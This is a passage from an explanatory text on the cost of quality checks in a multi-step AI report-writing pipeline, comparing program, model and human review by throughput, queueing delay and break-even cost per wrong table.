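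Automatic checks can increase the number of good reports a chain delivers for the same hours of human review. Suppose a person reviews finished reports from the report-writing chain for six hours a day, spends 10 minutes on each and never makes a mistake. The reviewer can handle 36 reports a day. Without earlier checks, 26.5% of them are faulty, so about 26 good reports leave the chain each day. With the program's and model's checks, only 5% of the reports reaching the reviewer are faulty, so about 34 good ones leave.

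Waiting times rise steeply as a reviewer approaches full capacity. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from arrival to verdict is the average review time divided by the fraction of time the reviewer is free. If reviews average 10 minutes, a report takes an average of 50 minutes, including the wait, when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 200 minutes at 95%. If reports arrive faster than the reviewer can check them, the queue keeps growing, as it did for Anthropic.

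### A program, a model or a person

We can compare the three kinds of check at the handoff after the second worker in the report-writing chain, when the figures are still in a table. The first two workers together cost 20 cents, and 9.75% of their tables are wrong. A rejected table goes back to the first worker.

Let Y be the share of tables that are right, c the price of the check in cents, m its miss rate and f its false reject rate. The check accepts a share

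A = Y(1 − f) + (1 − Y)m

Producing an accepted table costs (20 + c)/A, and (1 − Y)m/A of the accepted tables are wrong. The break-even cost of a wrong table is the increase in production cost divided by the fall in the share of wrong tables:

[(20 + c)/A − 20] ÷ [(1 − Y) − (1 − Y)m/A]

This extends Deming's k1/k2 rule to include rework and the check's mistakes. The price below for a person's check assumes a 10-minute review at $60 an hour, and all the error rates are assumed. The last column assumes that the second check covers only tables the program has accepted and that its errors are independent of the program's.

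| Check | Price | Misses | False rejects | Break-even as the only check | Break-even when added to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 cent | 10% | 0% | $0.35 | – |
| Model | 9 cents | 20% | 5% | $1.74 | $13 |
| Person | $10 | 10% | 2% | $129 | $1,075 |

If a wrong table costs $3, the program is clearly worth using. The model would also be worth using as the only check, but not in addition to the program, which leaves few wrong tables for it to find. Adding human review to the program is worthwhile only for very costly mistakes, such as a wrong figure that could lead to a bad investment.

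The break-even points rise if the checks tend to miss the same faults. If the second check missed half of the wrong tables that the program had accepted, the break-even point would be about $22 for the model and $1,970 for the person. The person's accuracy affects the break-even point much less than the price of the review does. As the only check, a person who missed 20% of wrong tables instead of 10% would have a break-even point of $146. Halving the review time while still missing 10% would lower the break-even point to about $65.

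Human review is sometimes required. In Claude Security, a product that finds flaws and suggests fixes, a person has to approve every fix before anyone can apply it, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. If the report-writing chain required a person to approve every table, running the program first would save 87 cents per accepted table, because fewer tables would need a second review. It would also cut the share of wrong tables after the review from 1.1% to 0.1%.

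Having a person recheck every table the model rejects would not make sense, however. Replacing a good table that the model rejected costs about 34 cents, including the checks, while having a person recover it costs $10.
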